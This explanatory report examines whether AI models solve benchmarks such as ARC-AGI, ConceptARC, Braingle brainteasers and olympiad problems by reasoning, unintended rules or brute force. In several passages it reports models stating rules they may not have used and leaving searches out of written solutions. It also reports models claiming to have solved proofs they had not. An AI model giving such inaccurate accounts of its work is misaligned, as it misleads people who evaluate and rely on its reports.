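Icecuber's score fell from 17.0% on the unpublished puzzles of the first version to 1.6% on those of the second. This drop alone does not show that the new puzzles are especially hard for brute force, because OpenAI's reasoning model o3 also fell, from 53.0% to 3.0%, and Chollet and colleagues treat anything below 5% as noise. The new puzzles were harder for every program, though at least two people solved each of them. Search was scoring well on them by the end of 2025, when a system by Poetiq had reached 54% at about $30 per puzzle. The system used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to revise candidate programs repeatedly, a search like Greenblatt's but guided by a much better model.

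A developer can also get around the design by training a model on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduces the third version, describes a process in which a model generates puzzles of the same kind, solves them, checks the solutions, and trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, few puzzles in the hidden set would be unfamiliar. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, by intent or by accident. It cites a test in which Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids as digits, with no mention of ARC or of colours, and correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta in its written reasoning. This is good evidence that the training data contained ARC puzzles, but many of the puzzles are public and any large collection of web text might include some, so the test does not show how much of the model's score came from them.

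### Games scored by the number of moves

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click cells. The player has to work out the controls and the goal by acting, without instructions, and then win a series of levels that get harder.

Blind trial and error can win a game eventually, so the score depends on how many actions the player takes. For each level the testers compare the player's number of actions, a, with the number h that a middle-ranked human needed, among first-time players who finished the level. The level score is

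S = min(1.15, (h/a)²),

and an unfinished level scores 0. If the human needed 10 actions, a player who needs 20 gets 25%, and one who needs 50 gets 4%. In official tests of large models, the testers stop a run at about five times the human number, so a player who wins only by long trial and error can hardly earn more than that 4%. This is the formula of the official scoring program as *VISTA* (2026) gives it. In the ARC-AGI-3 paper the printed formula puts the limit of 1.15 inside the square, which would allow 132%, although the accompanying text gives the maximum as 115%.

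Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level contributes 1/15 of the score and the last contributes 5/15. A player cannot make up for missing levels by being fast on the others, because the score for a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The designers ran programs that pressed keys at random, and aimed to accept a level only if random play won it no more than once in 10,000 attempts. They exempted opening levels, which serve as tutorials. In one public game, random play wins the first level once in 355 attempts.

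The score doesn't penalize brute-force search in simulation, because it counts only actions that affect the game, not reasoning or the use of outside tools. Once a player has worked out the rules, it can try a million sequences of moves in its own simulation and then play the best one. A high score therefore shows that the player needed little experience of the game, but the player may have used a lot of computation.

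At the launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that passes the game's images to the model and the model's moves back. Both scores are from games that ARC Prize keeps unpublished for testing commercial models. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter used features designed by OpenAI, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories.

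Memory made more difference than the amount of reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with its reasoning effort set to "none" still scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than with maximum effort on the Standard harness. OpenAI had seen the effect earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. A low score can reflect a poor memory rather than an inability to work out the rules. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores come from different harnesses, and the like-for-like figure for Astra is 62.7%.

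Astra's low number of actions is strong evidence against blind trial and error. On the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected even an AI that could win the games to explore far more than people do. It now reports that leading models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

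Astra's notes on the game, written in its own algebra-like shorthand, give some idea of how it did this. One note records the turn, the player's position, the direction the player is facing, and that the player is carrying nothing. Another lists, in order, which coloured parts to lengthen or shorten and by how much. Notes like these suggest that the model first worked out the rules and then planned several moves ahead.

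In a separate test with a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, added one for combat and one for moving patrols, and used another to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. Finding a route may well involve trying many paths, which is brute force. But the program needs the rules of the game before it can search, and working those out is the main thing the benchmark was meant to test.

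ARC Prize can't read the hidden reasoning behind the 99.9%, so the notes and programs from other runs are indirect evidence about it. The scores also can't show whether Astra had practised on similar games in training. The designers guarded against this by making the unpublished games differ from the public ones, which limits how much practice on the public games could help. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

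### Right grids from unintended rules

Search programs find a rule by trying many. A solver may also quickly find a rule that fits the examples but isn't the one the puzzle's author intended. Researchers can look for such rules with ConceptARC, a set of easier puzzles that Moskvichev and colleagues made in 2023. It covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below", with ten puzzles per concept and three new grids per puzzle, for a total of 480 test items. A solver that grasps a concept should be able to solve puzzles that use it in many different forms.

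Icecuber, which relies on search alone, averaged 51% on this test with three guesses per item, while people averaged 91%. GPT-4 averaged 19%. These are averages of the figures that Moskvichev and colleagues give for each concept. Icecuber's scores ranged from 23% on copying to 77% on extending something to a boundary, as one might expect of a program that does well only where its operations happen to suit the concept.

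In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave the 480 items to the reasoning models o3 (OpenAI), Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) and Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic). Each model had one attempt per item and had to state a rule as well as produce the finished grid. The team then classified each rule as "correct-intended" if it captured the concept behind the puzzle, "correct-unintended" if it fitted the examples in some other way, and "incorrect" if it did not fit them. Four members of the team independently classified the same 192 rules, and any two of them agreed 85% of the time on average.

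In the main comparison, the models received the grids as digits, could run Python programs, and were allowed a medium amount of reasoning. O3 got 75.6% of the grids right, Gemini 60.4% and Claude 55.0%. In data from the earlier study, people got 73% right on their first attempt. The table below shows the rules behind the correct grids.

| Solver | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
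|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The human figure is the least certain, because almost a fifth of the human rules were missing or too unclear to classify. If those rules followed the same pattern as the classified ones, the human share would be 9%. If all of them were unintended or incorrect, it would be 26%, about the same as for o3. That extreme is unlikely, but the true gap between people and these two models could be smaller than 20 percentage points. Nearly three quarters of o3's correct grids came with the intended rule, so Quanta Magazine went too far when it wrote of this study that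 the models looked as if they were gaming the system.

### One unintended rule in detail

In one ConceptARC puzzle, as in the made-up puzzle above, the answer is the colour in the middle of the grid. A person described the rule that way, and o3 gave an equivalent rule. Claude's rule was instead to choose the colour that occurs least often. If several colours tied, it chose the one with the second-smallest code number among them.

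Testers present the grids to language models as code numbers, with 0 for black, 1 for blue, 2 for red and so on. The first grids of the made-up puzzle become 2 2 5 2 2, then 1 3 4, then 7 7 7 4 7 7 7. Claude's rule works for all of them. In the first and third, the rarest number is in the middle. In the second, all three numbers occur once, and the second smallest, 3, happens to be in the middle. The new grid, 8 5 1, also has its second smallest number in the middle, so the rule gives the correct answer, grey. But if the cyan and grey cells change places, the grid becomes 5 8 1, and the rule still gives grey even though the middle cell is now cyan.

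The rule depends on an order that the puzzle's author never intended. Grey counts as "less than" cyan only because someone gave it a smaller number. Beger and colleagues found many rules that relied on these numbers. Other rules treated each example as a separate case, or described a simple picture with a long calculation on rows and columns. In one puzzle, only two answers seemed plausible, a cyan line along the top or one down the right-hand side. Any rule that produced either one would be right about half the time.

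More test items do not always expose an unintended rule. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, the solver had to identify the one at the bottom of the pile. Claude chose the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of its cells divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them. A shape at the bottom tends to have low density because the others cover parts of it. The rule fitted the examples and would also have given the right answers for the puzzle's other new grids. It would fail if a thin ring lay on top of a solid square, since the ring would have the lower density. Unintended rules were most common in puzzles about piles of shapes, where they made up 71% of the models' rules that fitted the examples, compared with about 30% on average.

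Some of these classifications are open to dispute. Gemini's rule for whether a cell lay inside a shape relied partly on checking for a path to the edge of the grid. The team counted this as unintended, though a mathematician might well define "outside" that way. The researchers describe such rules as a mismatch with the concepts that people use and that the puzzles were meant to test, but do not call them wrong.

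### Whether the unintended rules matter

A rule that fits the examples by accident should often fail on a new grid, and the study's figures support this. O3 got 363 of the 480 grids right. Combining this count with the shares of each type of rule shows that o3's grid was right about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, but only about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended rule that fitted the examples. The figures are about 95% and 54% for Gemini, and about 77% and 36% for Claude.

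Unintended rules are thus much more common among wrong answers than right ones, accounting for 52% of o3's incorrect grids and 21% of its correct ones. In this case the crude method matters even to someone who cares only about correct grids, because it makes the next grid less likely to be correct.

However, a model's type of rule for the same item can change from run to run. The team ran each model three times on 48 of the items, without Python. Overall rates hardly changed between runs, but only 54–56% of the items had the same type of rule in all three. A model that misses the intended rule once may find it on the next attempt.

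### Whether the stated rule was the rule used

All of this assumes that the models used the rules they stated. They may not have, since Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it adds did not match its method. In the ConceptARC study, a model reasoned first and then gave its answer, which stated the rule just before the grid. It could therefore have written the rule to fit a grid it had already found.

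The team checked whether each grid matched what the stated rule would produce. It did in 98% of o3's answers with digits, 94% of Gemini's and 92% of Claude's. When the grid is correct, a match is weak evidence about the method, because the intended rule and an unintended one can produce the same grid.

The wrong answers are more informative about whether o3 used the rules it stated. In about 61 cases, o3 stated an unintended rule and produced a wrong grid. Only about 2% of its grids, or roughly nine in the whole test, failed to match the rules it stated, so most of those 61 grids must be what the unintended rules produce. If o3 had used the intended rule and merely described it strangely, these grids should have been correct. It could still have made up a rule afterwards to justify a wrong grid, but that rule would also have had to fit all the examples, which is harder.

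This supports taking the unintended rules at face value, but it gives less support for doing the same with the intended ones. A model might state the rule that a person would give but reach the grid by a cruder method, in which case the 27% figure for o3 would be too low. The wording of the rules is also uncertain evidence. Beger and colleagues found that people's rules mentioned objects and shapes more often than the models' rules did, while the models' rules referred more to cells, rows and numbers. But people saw pictures while the models received digits, and the team acknowledges that nobody has tested what rules people would give if they saw digits.

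### Grids shown as images

When the models received the puzzles as images, their accuracy fell sharply. O3 produced correct grids for only 29.2% of items even with Python, and 5.6% without it. The share of items for which the models stated the intended rule fell less. The next table compares the share of correct grids with the share of intended rules, which counts all items whether or not the grid was right. The figures for rules with digits are calculated from the study's shares.

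| Model | Digits: correct grid | Digits: intended rule | Images: correct grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

With images, accuracy understated how often the models found the rule. Gemini stated the intended rule for four times as many items as it solved. For all three models, the difference is too large to be due to chance. Misreading the image explains much of it. Models often got the size of the grid wrong, put objects slightly out of place or confused colours. The team found such errors in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's. Python helped o3, probably because the model could use image-processing programs to read the grid.

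Even so, all three models found the intended rule less often with images than with digits, so badly drawn answers only partly explain the low scores. Whether accuracy is an unfair measure depends on the ability in question. For o3, the 40% is the relevant figure for working out a rule from a picture, and the 29% is the relevant figure for completing the picture.

When the grids were given as digits, accuracy overstated how often o3 and Gemini found the intended rule, but not how often Claude did. Claude found it as often as o3, but its accuracy was 20 points lower, partly because it more often failed to apply a rule it had stated correctly. Formatting also lowered its score, since the graders rejected grids with extra brackets or commas. In a run without Python, accepting such grids would have raised Claude's accuracy from 60.2% to 72.5%, so a ranking by accuracy can reflect formatting as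 well as reasoning.

### Replacing the digits with symbols

Beger and colleagues also tested a later model, GPT-5.2, on the public ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with each digit replaced by a symbol, such as an exclamation mark for 0 and a question mark for 1. The intended rules still work after this change, but rules that depend on the order of the numbers, or on whether they are odd or even, do not. Average accuracy over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2.

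The researchers conclude that GPT-5.2 had adapted too closely to the usual digits in training, and may have used shortcuts based on numbers. The test cannot separate these two explanations. A model may also find rows of punctuation harder to read. GPT-5.2 still solved about two thirds of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles when symbols replaced the digits, so most of its success there did not depend on the digits. The team did not classify the rules behind those answers, so some may still have come from other kinds of unintended rules.

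## Brainteasers solved by trying every possibility

People set up the search over programs in the grid puzzles, but a language model answering a brainteaser in plain text may start trying possibilities without being told to. Han, Xia and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *Creativity or Brute Force?*. They started with the 250 mathematical and 250 logical puzzles that users of the website Braingle had rated hardest. Members of a college mathematics club removed the ambiguous ones, leaving 242 mathematical and 236 logical puzzles, and wrote hints for any that had none. The puzzles need little specialist knowledge, and each comes with a solution written by a person.

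The team tested seven models: OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and three smaller models trained to imitate R1. It used four prompts. In the plain one, the team asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in the strict one, it warned that brute force, guess-and-check or unnecessary code would earn no credit. The other two were these same prompts with a hint added.

Han and colleagues define brute force as a simple, exhaustive search. Its typical signs, they write, are code, guess-and-check, and calculations that a person could not feasibly do. A creative solution uses an insight to reframe the problem so that it needs little calculation. They had o3 label every solution as brute force or not. Solutions labelled "not brute force" include routine algebra as well as creative insights, so the labels measure how often models used brute force, not how creative they were.

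### A six-digit number

In the study's main example, Braingle's *Rex and Ralph*, the solver must find a six-digit number ABCDEF whose digits are all different. The two-digit numbers AB, CD and EF are prime, A + B equals E + F, and the sum of all six digits equals EF. The final clue, which is very long, describes six rearrangements of the number. The first and last digits of their sum are E and F, in some order.

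The six rearrangements are simply the rotations of the number, in which the digits move round in a circle. For 416723, they are 416723, 167234, 672341, 723416, 234167 and 341672. When we add them, each column contains each of the six digits exactly once, so every column adds up to the digit sum. Therefore

sum of the six rotations = 111111 × (A + B + C + D + E + F).

The digit sum is EF, so the total is 111111 × EF. Its last digit is always F. Its first digit is E if E + F is at most 9; otherwise, a carry makes it E + 1. The long clue therefore just means that E + F is at most 9.

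Six different digits add up to at least 15 and at most 39. The primes in that range are 17, 19, 23, 29, 31 and 37, and the long clue rules out 19, 29 and 37. C and D must add up to the rest of the digit sum, EF − 2(E + F), which is 1 if EF is 17, 13 if it is 23, and 23 if it is 31. Two digits can't add up to 23, and only 0 and 1 add up to 1, but 17 already uses the 1. So EF is 23. A and B then add up to 5, which leaves 41 as the only possible prime, and C and D add up to 13, which leaves 67. The number is 416723.

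O3 checked the long clue last. It wrote out the six rotations of 416723, added them by hand to get 2,555,553, and confirmed that the total starts with 2 and ends with 3. Han and colleagues conclude that o3 checked far more candidates than necessary. They suggest that it ranks clues by length or complexity, though they give only this example.

The insight saves less work than this suggests, because without the long clue the same algebra leaves only four numbers: 416723, 476129, 830729 and 836129. Adding up the rotations of all four is tedious but just as conclusive. The order of the clues matters more to a solver who also skips the algebra, since there are 136,080 six-digit numbers with no repeated digit.

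### How often the models searched

The table shows each model's accuracy with the plain prompt, and its brute-force rate with the plain prompt and with the strict prompt plus a hint. All figures are percentages.

| Solver | Maths: correct | Maths: brute force, plain | Maths: brute force, strict + hint | Logic: correct | Logic: brute force, plain | Logic: brute force, strict + hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
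| o3 | 79.6 | 13.0 | 6.9 | 68.4 | 17.9 | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.8 | 20.0 | 14.4 | 44.6 | 16.5 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0 | 24.1 | 17.4 | 49.2 | 21.2 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 58.0 | 40.8 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 38.8 | 32.0 |
| R1-trained Llama 70B | 42.4 | 33.6 | 32.4 | 24.4 | 30.4 | 25.6 |
| R1-trained Qwen 14B | 41.2 | 37.6 | 37.6 | 22.0 | 37.6 | 37.2 |
| R1-trained Qwen 1.5B | 17.2 | 36.4 | 35.6 | 4.0 | 22.8 | 26.8 |
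| Human solutions | | 13.2 | | | 10.0 | |

The accuracies come from the paper's table of results, which differs in places from its running text. For example, o3's accuracy in mathematics with the strict prompt and a hint is 81.2% in the table but 88.8% in the text. The brute-force rates include both wrong and right solutions, so they don't show what share of the correct answers came from brute force.

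The three most accurate models used brute force least. This pattern doesn't hold among the other four, where DeepSeek V3 was the most accurate and used brute force most. O3 returned nothing for some of the hardest puzzles, and its rates exclude those puzzles.

In their conclusion, Han and colleagues write that models "frequently default to exhaustive search", especially on harder problems. This fairly describes V3, which used brute force about 40% of the time, but not o3. In mathematics, o3 used brute force on 13.0% of the puzzles it answered, compared with 11.0% for the human solutions to the same puzzles. The gap was wider in logic, at 17.9% against 8.5%. In the abstract, they write more cautiously that models find creative solutions in many cases. There is also little evidence that models use brute force more on harder problems. The mathematical puzzles on which o3 used it had an average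 difficulty rating of 2.81 on a scale from 1 to 4, and the others averaged 2.80. However, a difference would be hard to detect because the team had picked only difficult puzzles.

The strict prompt alone cut o3's brute-force rate in mathematics from 13.0% to 6.3%, while its accuracy stayed at 79.6%, so o3 apparently didn't need brute force for many of the puzzles where it had used it. The prompt had little effect on V3, whose rate fell from 40.8% to 38.4% in mathematics and rose from 38.8% to 40.0% in logic. Hints lowered the stronger models' rates in most cases.

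Han and colleagues also asked whether models use brute force because the cleverer solution is too hard for them. They had each model summarise the human solution to every puzzle, and report that brute force was more common where the summary was inadequate. This held in 20 of the 28 combinations of model and prompt for mathematics, but in only 15 of 28 for logic, which is close to chance. But with the plain prompt, o3 used brute force more often on mathematics puzzles where its summary was adequate (12.9%) than where it was not (10.0%).

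### O3 as its own judge

All these rates depend on o3's labels, and o3 also labelled its own solutions. The team checked o3's marking of right and wrong answers against their own judgement on 20 solutions per model and found no errors, but they report no such check for the brute-force label. If o3 is less likely to label solutions written in its own style as brute force, its low rate is partly an artefact.

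In a related task, Han and colleagues had both o3 and DeepSeek R1 divide solutions to the hardest mathematical puzzles into steps and mark the creative ones. In the human solutions, o3 found 2.1 creative steps on average and R1 found 3.9. In o3's solutions, o3 found 2.0 and R1 found 3.3. The counts depended heavily on the judge, but neither judge found more creative steps in o3's solutions than in the human ones. An independent judge might likewise change all the brute-force rates in the table and still leave o3 near the bottom.

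A bigger problem is that the judge sees only the written solution. In another puzzle, Sandy and Sue each have a whole number of dollars, at most a million. The clues imply that Sue's amount is 7/5 of Sandy's, and that moving the first digit of Sue's amount to the end gives Sandy's. The ratio alone leaves 142,857 pairs of amounts. After deriving the ratio, o3 wrote that "a direct check" gives $384,615 for Sandy and $538,461 for Sue. Han and colleagues take this to mean that o3 tried every possible amount. But they limited its output to 10,000 tokens, too few to write out that many checks, so o3 probably narrowed the range in some way it didn't report.

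When told to avoid brute force, o3 wrote Sue's amount as a first digit d followed by a number R, so that moving the digit could be expressed as an equation. For six-digit amounts, the equation gives d = 5 and R = 38,461. Here the instruction clearly led to a better written argument. In other cases, a model might search as before but leave the search out of its solution, which would count as an improvement under o3's labels. R1's low brute-force rates are doubtful for a similar reason. Han and colleagues left R1 out of their comparison of models' steps because it too often gave only a final answer, and a bare answer shows no sign of brute force. People also leave out their failed attempts, so the human rates may be too low as well.

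### When trying everything is reasonable

Han and colleagues regard brute force as a less sophisticated form of reasoning because it stops working when there are too many possibilities, though they accept that it works when there are few. In one Braingle puzzle, three students each take three of four subjects, and each makes four statements, exactly two of which are true. Each student leaves out one subject, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 arrangements. A program can check them instantly, so here brute force is as good as a proof. A person would find checking them all dull and look for a clever argument, which is easier to get wrong.

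O3 tended to use brute force on puzzles that suit it. With the plain prompt, it did so on 50% of the logic puzzles in which some statements are false. In mathematics, the rate was 26% for puzzles where the solver inserts symbols between given digits, such as making 90 from 3, 4 and 5. (The answer is 3/4 × 5!, where 5! means 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1.) There is no standard way to derive such an answer, so trying combinations is arguably the intended method. The rate was 3.5% for algebra and zero for puzzles about ordering people or things. Several of these groups contain fewer than 20 puzzles, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

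The number of possibilities can grow very fast. In a well-known puzzle, five houses differ in colour and in the owner's nationality, drink, pet and cigars. There are (5!)⁵, or about 25 billion, possible arrangements. A program that checks a million per second would need about seven hours to check them all. A sixth house would multiply the number of arrangements by 7,776, and the program would need about six years.

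A program can also place one item at a time and abandon a partial arrangement as soon as it breaks a clue, which makes the five-house puzzle easy. Each deduction shortens the search. Most good solutions combine deduction and search, including Braingle's solution to the six-digit puzzle, which starts with the rotations and then tries a short list of cases.

A model that searches in its written answer is much worse off than a program, because it has to write out every case and can make a mistake in each one. One puzzle asks for the only whole number that is not a palindrome (a number that reads the same in both directions) but whose cube is. DeepSeek V3 tried some small numbers and a few larger ones without finding the answer, then gave 26, although it had correctly calculated that 26³ is 17,576, which is not a palindrome. A short program would soon reach 2,201, whose cube is 10,662,526,601.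 But the program could not show that 2,201 is the only such number, because there are infinitely many numbers to check.

Models also scored lower on logic puzzles with many possible arrangements and simple clues than on those with few arrangements and complicated clues. Han and colleagues suggest that either brute force fails on the larger puzzles or models struggle with long chains of reasoning, but their data can't show which explanation is right. Either way, a correct answer to the puzzle with 64 arrangements is weak evidence that the model could solve one with 25 billion.

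### Knowing beforehand whether a shortcut applies

A solver can choose sensibly between a long method and a shortcut only if it notices the shortcut. *SenseMath* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with 4,800 multiple-choice arithmetic questions. The long method here is ordinary calculation. Some questions also have a legitimate shortcut, such as calculating 98 × 34 as 100 × 34 − 2 × 34, while matching control questions are meant to have none.

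The five models were small or fairly old, and the best was GPT-4.1-mini. On four-digit questions with a good shortcut, they used a shortcut in 20–39% of answers when given a plain step-by-step prompt, and in 68–86% when the prompt encouraged easy calculations and number sense. An automated judge labeled the answers, and a person who checked 100 of the labels found somewhat more shortcuts than the judge had. Shortcuts helped more with larger numbers. On questions with a good shortcut, the encouraging prompt raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy from 99% to 100% with two-digit numbers and from 80% to 95% with eight-digit numbers.

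Zhuang and colleagues then showed the models a question and asked whether a clever observation would make it much faster to solve. The models almost always said yes, so they were right on 83–100% of the questions with a good shortcut but on only 0–21% of the controls without one. GPT-4.1-mini was better at recognising whether a finished solution used a shortcut, and classified 91% of solutions correctly. GPT-4o-mini classified 70% correctly, including only 58% of those that used ordinary calculation. The evidence that models recognise shortcuts better than they predict them therefore comes mainly from one model.

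Some of the models' yes answers may also have been reasonable. One published control question asks for 33 × 87 and offers 3031, 2973, 3187 and 2871. The answer must end in 1, because the last digits multiply to 21, and it must be less than 33 × 90 = 2970. That leaves only 2871, although Zhuang and colleagues say nobody can eliminate any of the options without calculating. The team filtered the questions before using them for the judging task and may have removed cases like this. If some remained, the models' scores on the controls are too low. GPT-4o-mini, however, said yes to every question, so its answers didn't distinguish questions with a shortcut from those without one.

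## Olympiad problems with right answers and faulty proofs

The brainteaser study marked solutions only by their final answers. Mathematics contests allow a stricter test, because some require only a number and others require a proof. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) gives strong high-school students 15 questions whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Students who do well can qualify for the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which has six problems. Each requires a proof, meaning an argument that shows why the answer must be right. Graders award up to 7 points per problem, so the maximum is 42. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) uses the same format.

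A solver can find the right number by spotting a pattern, testing a convenient case or remembering a similar problem, without proving it. These shortcuts hardly ever produce a valid proof, so a valid proof is much stronger evidence of mathematical reasoning than a correct number, unless the model has memorised the proof. To guard against memorisation, researchers like to test models on contests that have just taken place.

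### Guessing from small cases

Suppose chords join every pair of n points on a circle, and no three chords cross at the same point. For one to five points, the disc is divided into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. Six points give 31 regions, one fewer than the doubling in the earlier cases would suggest.

To get the true formula, draw the chords one at a time. Each new chord adds one region, plus one more for every earlier chord it crosses. The total is therefore 1 plus the number of chords plus the number of crossings. There is one chord for every pair of points and one crossing for every four points, because four points form a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross once. So

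regions = 1 + n(n − 1)/2 + n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24.

This is 1 + 10 + 5 = 16 for five points and 1 + 15 + 15 = 31 for six. For ten points it is 256, while doubling gives 512.

Suppose a contest asks how many regions a circle is divided into when five points on it are all joined by chords. A student who has counted the regions for up to four points and doubles the last result will write 16 and get full marks. Doubling gives the wrong answer for every larger number of points. A grader who asked for a proof would notice the problem even with five points, because the student has no reason for the doubling.

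### Contest results in early 2025

*Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 455 problems from the IMO shortlists of 2009 to 2023. Seven evaluators with olympiad medals or doctoral-level training read the solutions. DeepSeek's R1 did best, with 3.8% fully correct. Since 3.8% of 455 doesn't match any whole number of solutions, each model must have attempted only part of the set (4 out of 104 would fit).

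Some of the problems ask for a definite answer. On those, R1 was right 63.2% of the time, but none of its right answers came with a valid solution. OpenAI's o3-mini was right 48.3% of the time, and 14.3% of its right answers came with a valid solution. For o1, the figures were 30.8% and 12.5%. The 14.3% and 12.5% may rest on very few solutions, since they equal one in seven and one in eight, but no model came close to giving valid solutions for most of its right answers.

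Mahdavi and colleagues sorted the errors into six kinds: proof by example, proposing a method without justifying it, inventing facts, assuming the conclusion, trial and error, and miscalculation. Invented facts were the most common error in four of the five models. Proof by example and trial and error were more common on problems with a final answer, as one would expect if models often guessed the answer. In one illustration, a model is asked to find all functions f for which f(x² − y²) = x f(x) − y f(y). It tries f(x) = kx, checks that this works, and stops. The answer is correct, but the model has not shown that no other solutions exist, which is the harder half of the problem.

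The researchers conclude that models reach such answers by heuristics and educated guesses. Some answers may also have come from memory, since the shortlists and their solutions had been online for years.

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, reduced that risk by testing their first models on the March 2025 USAMO within hours of its release. Two graders marked each solution, all of them former members of national IMO teams or finalists in the selection for them. Eleven models attempted every problem four times. A version of R1 that DeepSeek released two months after the contest had the best average, 12.6 points out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 10.3, o3 got 9.1 and o4-mini got 8.0. The other seven scored 2.0 or less, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas people who fail to solve an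 olympiad problem usually know it.

The fifth problem shows that a correct answer can earn few points in such a contest. The task is to find every k for which the sum of the kth powers of the entries in row n of Pascal's triangle is divisible by n + 1, for every n. The row for n = 2 is 1, 2, 1, so (2ᵏ + 2)/3 must be a whole number. Its values for k = 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 4/3, 2, 10/3 and 6, and it is whole only when k is even. This rules out every odd k and suggests, correctly, that every even k works. Nearly all the difficulty lies in proving that for every n. The highest average score on this problem was 0.3 points out of 7. One model, QwQ, correctly worked out that all even numbers qualify but boxed only "2" as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards models for a boxed answer. They also found that models often assumed without proof that a pattern from small cases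 would continue.

### Checking every step

The USAMO's problems are different from the AIME's and harder, which complicates comparing the two. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by grading each solution twice, once for its answer and once for its argument. Its test, IneqMath, has 200 new problems written by IMO-level medallists. In about half, the model must find the best constant in an inequality, and in the rest it must choose the right relation, such as ≤ or ≥, between two expressions.

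One of their practice problems asks for the largest C such that, for all real numbers a, b and c,

√(a² + (1 − b)²) + √(b² + (1 − c)²) + √(c² + (1 − a)²) ≥ C.

Setting all three numbers to 1/2 gives 3√2/2, or about 2.12, which is the right answer. (The published problem mistakenly has > instead of ≥, since the two sides are equal at this point.) But this one trial shows only that C cannot be larger. To prove that the sum is never below 3√2/2, we can treat each square root as the length of a step on a map. The first step goes a to the east and 1 − b to the north. With s = a + b + c, the three steps together lead s to the east and 3 − s to the north. A path is at least as long as the straight line between its ends, so the sum is at least √(s² + (3 − s)²), which has its minimum, 3√2/2, at s = 3/2.

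The team asked 29 models for rigorous solutions and used other language models as judges. One judge checked the answer. Four more looked for conclusions drawn from a few examples, missing steps, unjustified rounding and wrong arithmetic, and a solution had to pass all five checks. On average, models got 43.0% of the answers right, but 5.0% of their solutions passed every check. Grok 3 mini got 71.5% of the answers right and o1 got 62.5%, but only 6.0% and 8.0% of their solutions passed. OpenAI's o3 got fewer answers right than either, at 37.0%, but more of its solutions passed, at 21.0%.

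Missing steps were the most common fault, found in 85.0% of solutions. The standard is strict, since a single gap fails a solution that an olympiad grader might mark down by only a point or two. The judges seem reasonably accurate. Three of the four that checked steps matched human labels on 91–96% of a sample. The fourth, which checked arithmetic, matched on only 71%, but it rejected few solutions.

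A limit of 10,000 tokens per solution distorted some of the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 7.0% of the answers right and 6.0% of its solutions passed, probably because it often ran out of tokens. In a later experiment on 40 of the problems, 43% of its solutions passed. But raising the limit to 40,000 tokens left o1's score at 8.0%. So by the middle of 2025, models already differed widely in how often they could justify their answers.

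### Gold medals and new problems

In July 2025, Google and OpenAI announced that advanced versions of their models had performed at gold-medal level on that year's IMO. *REFGRADER* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) reports that the companies claimed to have solved five of the six problems within the exam time. Huang and Yang reported the same result for the public Gemini 2.5 Pro, run in a multi-step workflow. Months earlier, that model had earned a quarter of the points on the USAMO in single attempts.

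Google's researchers then published IMO-Bench, the tests they had used while developing their gold-medal model, in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). IMO-Bench includes 400 contest problems with short answers, which experts had altered to make memorised answers useless, and 60 problems that require proofs. Human experts graded the proofs from 0 to 7. The table shows some models' scores as percentages.

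| Model | Short answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 80.0 | 89.0 | 65.7 |
| Grok 4 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 18.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2 | 55.2 | 17.6 |
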